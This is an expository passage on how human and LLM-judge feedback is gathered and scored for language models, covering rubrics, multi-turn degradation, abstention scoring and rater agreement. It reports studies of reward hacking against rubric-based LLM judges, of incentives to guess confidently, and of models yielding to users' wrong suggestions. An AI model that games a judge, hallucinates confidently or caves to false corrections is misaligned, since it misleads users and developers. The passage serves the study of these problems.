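- **Crucial omission:** a database command loses the condition that limits it to inactive accounts.
- **Swapped entity:** the answer names the wrong software library for handling a table of data.
- **Reversed logic:** an installation goes ahead only if the user is not an administrator.

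The researchers asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve each faulty answer with and without feedback.

In the omission example, the correct command was `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`, and the faulty one was `DELETE FROM users`, which deletes every account. The table shows what a user might reply at each level of feedback and how often the models repaired errors of all four kinds.

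| Feedback | Possible reply | What the model still has to work out | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Whether there is an error, where it is and how to fix it | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | "Wrong." | Where the error is and how to fix it | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | "That would delete active accounts too." | How to fix it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
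| Names the fix | "You forgot WHERE status = 'inactive'." | Nothing | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The figures for the small model come from the paper's tables. In the text, the gain is slightly larger, from 42.7 percent without feedback to 77.9 percent with the fix.

For both models, the single word "wrong" gave about a third of the benefit of the full correction. Such a bare objection can also mislead a model. When the error was reversed causality, the large model repaired 79.6 percent of answers after a bare objection and 84.8 percent with no feedback, although the samples were small enough for the difference to be chance. Naming the fix helped the small model most, presumably because it was worse at finding errors itself.

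Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The large model resolved 89 percent of the issues with feedback and 70 percent without it, while the small model resolved 53 percent with feedback and 26 percent without it. They kept only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. For example, they excluded feedback from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. The results therefore mainly concern accuracy rather than fitting an answer to one person.

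The real-conversation figures are also much less certain. An LLM judge decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and human annotators checked a sample. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. These scores appear to compare the annotators with the judge, rather than with each other. For real conversations, the judge checked only whether the revision did what the user said, so a model that obeyed a mistaken user could count as successful.

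### Repairs that a judge overlooks

The same experiments may explain why some earlier studies found user feedback unhelpful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two revisions of the same answer, one made with feedback and one without, and asked which was better. In the tests with planted errors and the large model, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8 percent of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2 percent, and called the rest ties.

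That could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the error. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed it and the other had not. In these cases, the judge should have preferred the corrected answer every time.

| Repaired answer preferred by the judge | Large model's revisions | Small model's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | 34.0% | 54.0% |

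The planted errors are better evidence than the second row, which depends on the same uncertain verdicts about whether an issue was resolved. The judge still did not prefer the repaired answer in 45 percent of the large model's cases with planted errors.

The judge could detect these errors when little else differed between the answers, choosing the original over its faulty version at least 96.6 percent of the time. But revisions differ in many other ways. Those made without feedback contained more changes of style, such as better formatting, and the judge seems to have given these too much weight.

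Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suspected that models are poor judges of errors they cannot fix, so they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose the corrected answer 87.7 percent of the time when it had been able to fix the error on its own, but 72.2 percent when it had needed feedback. A developer who relies on such a judge could discard user feedback in the cases where it supplies something the model lacks.

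### Losing track over many turns

A model can handle a conversation badly as corrections accumulate, even if each one is accurate. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, and the model answers three hours. The user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay now gains only 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours, and the model has to discard its earlier result instead of adjusting it.

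*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split this problem and about 600 other tasks into small pieces of information. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested scored 39 percent lower on average than when they received the whole request at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

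The models' reliability declined more than their ability. Scores in the best runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Lowering the temperature did little to help, because one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation. Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem to models answering before they have enough information, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relying on their own earlier answers. They also point to models giving too much weight to the first and last turns and writing long replies that introduce further assumptions.

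Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and later studies find the problem in newer ones, though often in a milder form. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models that answered questions using document search. Spreading a question over several turns reduced answer quality by 11.7 percent when the search used all the user's messages, and by 16.3 percent when it used only the latest one. The tasks differed from Laban and Hayashi's, so the smaller loss does not show how much models have improved.

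In programming, a new requirement can break code that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) follows 542 tasks through eight turns with six models. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 percent of tasks lost previously correct behavior, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept new kinds of input did the most damage, because the added code must be compatible with everything before it. A user who asks for such a change should also have the earlier tests rerun.

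*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score from a judge fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first question. The later questions may have been harder, an explanation that the experiments with split requests rule out for their own results but not for this one.

The problem does not affect every task. When Laban and Hayashi had two models translate a document a few sentences at a time, quality did not fall, because each new sentence left the existing translation valid. The problem arises when new information changes the whole answer.

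### When the user is wrong

A model that always accepts corrections will accept false ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users object to half of the wrong answers and 5 percent of the right ones. They will object to 50 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so only about 53 percent of their objections will be justified. If the users were experts who objected to half of the wrong answers but just 1 percent of the right ones, about 85 percent would be justified. In either case, the model should check its answer again before changing it. An objection that gives a reason is more useful because the model can check the reason.

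Models often give in to a user's wrong suggestions, and training on human approval can strengthen this tendency. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tests this with medical questions and a user who makes one wrong suggestion after another. Larger models were better at keeping a correct answer but much worse at continuing to decline to answer when that was the right response. Under pressure, the rate at which three of the more capable models correctly declined fell by 29.5, 41.5 and 50 percentage points.

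This is a particular danger for someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms and keeps proposing diagnoses. The model's first answer may correctly be that the diagnosis is uncertain, but a later answer may settle on one of the user's guesses. The user could instead ask what evidence would distinguish the possibilities, which does not push the model toward any of them.

### When to start again

A model's mistaken answers remain in the text it uses to generate later replies. Starting a new conversation removes them. Laban and Hayashi tested two older models on four kinds of task, comparing several ways of giving them the same information.

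| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the information in a list at the end of the conversation helped, but giving the same information in a single message worked much better. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher when the list stood alone.

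Laban and Hayashi therefore recommend asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the result to a new conversation. The user should read that summary first, since it may list the model's own assumptions as requirements. Restarting makes most sense when several requirements affect one another, or when the model keeps repeating an error after a clear correction. If only one sentence or number is wrong, an edit or a message specifying the fix takes less work and leaves the rest unchanged.

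Software can also consolidate the user's messages. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) uses a second model to rewrite them as one explicit request before they reach the assistant, and reports that this recovers much of the lost performance. In document search, Handa and Azad found that repeating earlier messages nearly closed the gap, but only for some search methods.

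A new conversation does not undo an agent's changes to files, so the user has to restore the files or describe their current state in the new request.

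## Deciding what people should judge and how they should record it

A correction typed into a chat helps one person with one output. To improve a model for everyone, a developer needs thousands of judgments that mean roughly the same thing. Before anyone starts rating, the developer therefore has to decide what counts as a good output and whether people will record their judgments as a yes or no, a score, a choice between two outputs, a correction or in some other format. Raters without an agreed standard record their own tastes, however detailed the format is. A rater may also spend ten minutes finding an error and leave only a thumbs-down because the format is too crude to record more.

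### Written guidelines

Raters usually work from a written guide. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes leaked guides for the contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. One of them asks for replies that understand the user's intent, give helpful and accurate assistance, and have a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. The contractors work in three stages:

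1. They read a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation and sometimes comes with a summary of the user's earlier requests.
2. They summarize what they think the user wants.
3. They rate and criticize a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated.

The second stage matters because a rater has to guess the user's aim. In the earlier lease example, one rater might write "wants an overview of the main terms" and another "wants to know what the landlord forbids". They would then rate the same summary differently, and their notes would show the developer why. Raters who write down the aim first should also be less likely to change their minds about what the user asked for when they read a fluent reply.

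The guide's sentence covers relevance, accuracy and style. Each needs its own score because a combined score wouldn't show which one failed, as with the mistranslated Portuguese sentence earlier.

### Checking one claim at a time

A single accuracy score is hard to give when an answer is partly right. "The lease runs for 12 months, allows one dog and requires two months' notice" contains three claims that a rater can check separately against the lease. If only the notice period is wrong, the rater marks that claim as an error and the other two as correct, so the developer knows which claim is wrong.

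Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used this approach on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that the Gemini model writes above ordinary search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and split the resulting overviews into 24,060 statements. A classifier then compared the statements with the web pages that the overviews cited. Each statement received one of four verdicts:

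- **Supported:** a cited page backs the statement.
- **Unsupported:** the software could read every cited page, and none backs the statement.
- **Indeterminate:** the readable pages do not back the statement, but at least one page was unavailable.
- **Uncited:** the overview gives no source.

About half of the statements had a source that the classifier could check. After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of these. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims without a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview's advice to keep the child awake did not appear in any of the cited pages.

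A cited page can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. When Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians, they found no relationship between accuracy and how well the cited pages supported the statements. A guide therefore has to specify whether raters should check a claim against a given document or find out whether the claim is true.

Checking claims also misses whatever the answer leaves out. A reply to the parent with only one true sentence about bruises would have no errors, but it would be useless if the child was vomiting. To catch omissions, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer contains.

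### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric records that decision as a list of criteria, usually with points attached. Experts write the list once for each request, and an LLM judge can then apply it to any number of outputs. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries.

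Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In examples from Agnoli and colleagues, a reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a sore throat has three criteria:

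- states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (+7)
- lists symptoms that call for a doctor (+5)
- suggests taking leftover antibiotics (−8)

The maximum is 12 points. A reply that meets only the first criterion scores 7/12, or 58 percent. A reply that meets all three criteria scores 4/12, or 33 percent, because the penalty for the dangerous suggestion is larger than the credit for the additional useful content.

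HealthBench also labels its criteria by the quality they measure, so each quality can be scored separately. The AI Overviews earned 38.2 percent of all available points, including 54.2 percent of those for accuracy and 21.6 percent of those for completeness. An overview can lose accuracy points by omitting correct information, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46 percent of what the overviews stated was false. The criteria that describe specific inaccurate or harmful claims are a more direct measure of such content. Where the physicians had anticipated such a claim, 22.2 percent of the overviews contained one. The completeness score may be low partly because the physicians wrote their criteria for a chatbot's replies, not for search summaries.

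An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets. Agnoli and colleagues confirmed, on a sample of 3,000 judgments, OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than physicians agree with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician, although neither figure is high.

### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

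*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires each criterion to be a clear yes-or-no question, measure exactly one thing, not overlap with the others, and fit the particular conversation. "Medically accurate" is too general to meet the last requirement. "Accurate and complete" has the same problem and also measures two things. Together, the criteria should cover everything a physician would care about in the reply.

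Specific criteria seem easier to apply consistently. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), a study of simulated medical consultations, found that narrow items written for each case gave more reproducible results than several of the broad ratings used for every case.

The drawback is that somebody has to write a new list for every request. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese test of online consultations, reduces the work by having a model draft each rubric from a real physician's reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and overlooked risks, and a model revises the draft, repeating this as needed. Physicians also remove criteria that only the original reply could meet, so that a different but equally good answer can score well. *Health-SCORE* (2026) saves effort by grouping HealthBench criteria that express the same principle and condensing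 them into 29 reusable ones.

However, reusable criteria can be too general. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training models with one fixed list for all requests, including items such as "response is concise", worked less well than using rubrics specific to each request. The fixed list didn't cover what each question required or the mistakes models tended to make in answering it.

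### Training on a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics are a better training signal than plain scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In most versions of the experiment, an LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning favored the higher-scored replies. The versions differed in what the judge saw before scoring.

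| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge saw only the request and reply | 23.9% |
| Judge also saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge also saw a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge also saw a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Judge also saw a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

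The judge used the same ten-point scale in the last five rows, so the 12-point gain from the second row to the last came from the standard it applied, not from how it recorded its verdict. Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as those written by physicians. But if the reference answer contains an error, training with the rubric will reward that error.

The first row suggests that experts may contribute more by writing criteria than by writing sample answers. Their answers have also become less useful as examples for models to imitate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve 2024 models' answers by editing them, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than doctors. Part of that lead may come from the rubric, since three sensible sentences from a doctor meet fewer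 criteria than a page from a model.

The test also favored training on rubrics, because HealthBench uses rubrics and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in both training and testing. A model could have improved its score by learning what this judge rewards. Gunjal and colleagues did find a smaller gain, up to 7 percent in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test that does not depend on a judge.

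A later study from the same company, Scale AI, shows that the concern was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Three much stronger models then checked the criteria that the trained model had newly started to meet, according to GPT-4o-mini. On medical questions, all three rejected 39 percent of these early in training and 65 percent by the end. When a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, replaced GPT-4o-mini, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

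Many of the judges' mistakes involved breaking the rules for good criteria. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one. In another third, the judge credited something that was only implied or incomplete in the reply. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or just the right general topic.

A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model they had started from. When the three strong judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of requests. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They also rated several qualities separately on a seven-point scale, without the rubric:

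| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Training on the rubric made the answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the criteria. In their rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 8.6 percent depended on being correct or on leaving something out. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could be false or irrelevant. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, and the longer answers in this study contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational and comes from a single training run per setting. All three judges were models, but they agreed on the direction of every change.

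Whether adding criteria for likely mistakes helps depends on who writes them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the model-written criteria about mistakes made no difference to the score. They think this is because predicting a model's worst errors takes human experience. Mahmoud and colleagues propose updating the rubric as new faults appear during training, but have not tested this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria during training, which makes it harder for a model to cater to a fixed list. Developers can also penalize length directly. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 test of clinical tasks, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

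When part of a task has a checkable answer, developers can score that part with a program and the rest with a rubric. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites work in which this combination did better than either method alone. Whichever methods they use, developers should occasionally ask people who have not seen the rubric which answer is better, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the decline only when they removed the rubric.

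### Scoring "I don't know"

The answer "I don't know" contains no false claims but has little relevance, so evaluators need to decide how to score it. If only correct answers earn points, it scores zero, the same as an error. Guessing then never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so a model trained or selected on such scores learns to guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason models still make confident false statements. An earlier version of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

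A penalty for errors removes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

This is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only if the model is more than t confident.

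With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70 percent, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. At 75 percent, answering and declining both have an expected score of zero.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table's first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the last three apply different penalties to them.

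| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| If an error costs 1 point (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 |
| If an error costs 3 points (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors as GPT-5-thinking-mini. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse their order. But GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46 percent of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of 1 point or more per error, it would have scored higher by answering none. Neither model was told about these penalties, which is why Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question.

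Kalai and colleagues tested this with four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, a sign of overconfidence. The researchers then added a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This reduced accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring rule was stated, the precaution improved the score at every penalty.

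The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A guide for raters could likewise set a higher penalty for getting a drug dose wrong than for getting a film's release date wrong.

Developers can use the same kind of scoring in training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for an error, which corresponds to t = 0.5. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an admission the same full point as a correct answer. A model could then get a perfect score by never answering, but the method avoids this by starting from a model that already answers questions and changing its behavior as little as possible. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely declined before, declined 55.2 percent of the questions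 on one factual test, while the share it answered correctly fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms.

If a model is right on only 20 percent of questions at the start of training, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer favors declining every question, and the model may stop answering before it can improve. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and reports that it can prevent gains in accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for declining directly controls the balance between accuracy and false statements.

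Another option is to have the model state its confidence and score that as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. Under squared error, for example, if an answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, stating 75 percent gives an average error of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, while stating 100 percent gives 0.25. Accurate confidence figures let each user decide how much confidence is enough, so the developer does not have to choose one threshold for everyone.

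### How much each form records

Once the standard is settled, the format people use to record what they think determines how much of their judgment reaches the developer. One way to compare formats is to count the bits each can carry, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If 90 percent of outputs are acceptable, it carries less than half a bit on average, because the developer can usually guess the answer. A rating on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits, but if raters use only 7 and 8, it carries no more than a yes-or-no verdict can.

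On a scale, a strict rater's 6 may also mean the same as a lenient rater's 8. Describing each level in the guide helps. A pairwise comparison avoids the problem, since both raters can agree on which of two outputs is better, but it gives at most one bit of information for reading two outputs. Ranking four outputs is more efficient because there are 24 possible orders, so a ranking gives up to 4.6 bits.

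A comparison also does not show whether either output is good. The preferred answer about ketchup and smoothies, quoted earlier, was false. Gunjal and colleagues note that training on comparisons requires many of them, and that the resulting reward models tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting. Comparisons are most useful when quality is easier to recognize than to define, as with tone or the look of a picture.

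Marks on an output show where the problem is. In an eight-word sentence, each word can be marked or not, which gives 256 possible combinations, or 8 bits of information. A correction also shows what should be there instead, and choosing one replacement from 10,000 equally likely words provides about 13 bits. Free text has no fixed limit, and people can use it to point out something the output leaves out, such as a warning.

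More bits do not always help. They may describe something irrelevant, or the person may be too tired to get them right.

### Testing four forms on video descriptions

Researchers led from the University of Florida measured both the effort and the benefit. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, showed people short video clips with written descriptions, half of which contained errors. In one example, the description was "Person carries bags of books up the stairs", but the person was carrying paper towels. Each participant used one of four forms throughout:

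- **Yes or no:** "No."
- **Marked words:** the participant selects "bags of books".
- **Correction:** the participant replaces "bags of books" with "paper towels".
- **Free text:** "Person carries paper towels up the stairs."

The participants reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes for extra credit. The researchers excluded 13 of the 149 for poor feedback, which left 31 to 35 people per form.

Yes-or-no verdicts were the fastest. Marking words took longer, and corrections and free text took much longer still, with no clear difference between those two overall. On the usual effect-size scale, where 0.8 counts as large, yes-or-no verdicts differed from marked words by 1.5 and from the two typed forms by about 4.7.

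To measure quality, the researchers divided each description into parts, such as the person, action, object and place, and counted how many the participant had handled correctly. Free text scored highest on average, but in the last quarter of the session its quality fell below that of marked words and corrections, and people wrote it faster than they made corrections. They had apparently begun to write less carefully. Marked words and corrections kept their quality better, perhaps because both direct attention to individual words.

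The scores somewhat favor free text because a yes-or-no verdict could earn only 0 or 1, while people who added correct details in free text or corrections could score above 1. Shahriari and colleagues therefore gave more weight to changes over time than to absolute scores.

They then fine-tuned two models that process video and text to decide whether a description was accurate, using each form of feedback in turn.

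| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Marked words | 80% | 57% |
| Corrections | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the best results, followed by corrections, but yes-or-no verdicts achieved much of the gain with far less effort. Marking the wrong words took longer than giving yes-or-no verdicts and was no more useful. The researchers suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong, which would make the marks inconsistent.

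These accuracies are weak evidence about training, however. The researchers used 80 clips for training and only 10 for testing, so differences of a few points mean little. The models also received the feedback in the prompt. With the yes-or-no form, for example, the user's answer "NO" appeared before the question of whether the description was accurate. The results therefore show how well a model can use feedback it is given, but not whether it learned to judge a video that nobody has reviewed.

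Shahriari and colleagues also asked whether a language model could turn low-effort feedback into something like free text. It could when the feedback already contained the right answer. Rewriting corrections as full sentences raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68 to 82 percent. Rewriting marked words lowered it from 57 to 39 percent, and rewriting yes-or-no verdicts lowered it from 65 to 26 percent. When the feedback indicated only that something was wrong, the language model made up a plausible replacement.

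### Marking regions of an image

If a generated portrait has a hand with six fingers, people can point to the hand much more easily than they can describe where it is. A low score for the whole picture would also count against the face and background, which may have nothing wrong with them.

Early feedback on image generators consisted mostly of scores and comparisons. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) instead had people mark the regions of about 18,000 generated images that looked implausible or did not match the request. The annotators also selected the words of the request that the image had left out or got wrong. These labels separate flaws in the picture itself, such as an extra finger, from failures to follow the request, such as a blue car in place of a red one.

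The annotators also marked words in the prompt because a missing object leaves no faulty region to mark in the image. If someone asks for a dog and a cat and the picture shows only a dog, the annotator can select "cat".

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict such marks on new images. Software could then regenerate only the faulty region. They also used the predictions to choose good images for fine-tuning, which improved even an image generator whose pictures the annotators had never seen.

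### Matching the form to the purpose

A project can combine several forms of feedback. For instance, many people could give quick yes-or-no verdicts, and a few experts could then correct the outputs that failed. People's free-text answers become less careful within half an hour, so it makes sense to ask for them early and in short sessions.

| Purpose | Suitable form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how often outputs are acceptable | Yes-or-no verdict | One overlooked detail reverses the verdict |
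| Track relevance, accuracy and style separately | One scale for each, with every level described | Raters use the levels differently |
| Choose between versions that differ in tone or appearance | Pairwise comparison or ranking | The preferred output may still be false |
| Find factual errors in a long answer | Verdict on each claim | Omissions go unnoticed |
| Locate faults in a picture | Marked regions, plus marked words of the request | People draw the boundaries differently |
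| Teach the right fact, wording or code | Correction | The person has to know the answer |
| Discover problems nobody expected | Free text | Quality falls as people tire |
| Apply expert standards to thousands of outputs | Rubric with an LLM judge | The model learns to add material |
| Teach a model when to decline | Right, wrong or no answer, with a penalty for errors | The model declines too often |

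## Choosing raters, checking their agreement and choosing what to show them

Users are usually the best judges of relevance and subject experts the best judges of accuracy, but experts cost the most. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, are cheap and numerous, and a large group can reflect a range of tastes. But like other hired raters, they have to guess what the user wanted.

Protecting users' privacy makes it harder for raters to guess what users need. Cox says that OpenAI filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, and that the company concedes the filter can remove too much. If someone in La Paz, 3,600 meters up, asked how long to boil an egg and the filter deleted the city, a rater would probably approve the answer "about six minutes", even though eggs take longer to cook at that altitude.

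### Where experts and crowd workers differ

Crowd workers can agree with one another and still disagree with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Fabbri and colleagues had both groups rate summaries. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero, even though the crowd workers agreed among themselves fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. The crowd workers also gave each summary similar scores for every quality, which is known as a halo effect, so a pleasant style may have raised their scores for accuracy.

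*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares summary ratings from crowd workers and LLM judges with those from experts. On consistency (whether a summary's facts match its source), the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with the experts, worse than chance, while Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.65. Some of this gap may come from how people used the scale, since the experts gave mostly high scores for consistency and the crowd spread theirs out. On fluency, Gemma 3 agreed with the experts as poorly as the crowd did.

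*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern beyond summaries, in text-labeling tasks from 14 papers. Crowd workers' agreement with three other human coders averaged an alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models, and the models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. Both figures are low, but they suggest that a developer could use an LLM judge instead of a crowd for such work and spend the money on a few experts.

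Expertise can matter for judging tone as well as fact. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines replies to people describing their troubles. In 48 percent of the conversations where the experts' median judgment was that the reply was dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in it. No two experts disagreed in this way. The chance that at least one rater dissents grows with the number of raters, so 48 percent is not the rate at which a typical crowd worker disagreed with the experts.

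How closely experts' knowledge matches the topic affects how they respond when a model disagrees with them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares specialists in the exact topic of a research answer with "near-experts", whose knowledge was less specific. When their verdict differed from a model's, both groups kept their own about 15 to 17 percent of the time. The near-experts deferred to the model more often, while the specialists tended to call the difference subjective. Developers should therefore record a rater's verdict before showing them a model's.

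### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who both call nearly everything accurate will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers:

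| | Rater B: accurate | Rater B: inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: accurate | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: inaccurate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so pₒ is 0.80. Each says "accurate" 80 percent of the time, so by chance both would say it on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of answers, and both would say "inaccurate" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. That makes pₑ 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The low value reflects weak agreement about faults, since at least one rater finds a fault in 30 answers but both do in only 10. If each rater had used the two labels equally often, the same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

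Kappa is uninformative when almost every item has the same label. In a check described in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5 percent, exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa was 0. The annotators may have been excellent, but the sample contained too few bad pairs to show it. Reporting raw agreement alongside kappa makes such cases easy to recognize.

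For ordered scales, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters. None of these measures shows whether the raters are right, as the crowd workers' summary ratings illustrate.

### Agreement in preference data

Published data sets often report agreement only after their makers have removed the ratings that disagreed most. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual ratings behind two data sets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It reports much lower agreement than the figures for cleaned data in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

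| Data | Weighted kappa | Ratings included |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | 0.27 | All |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | 0.39 | All |
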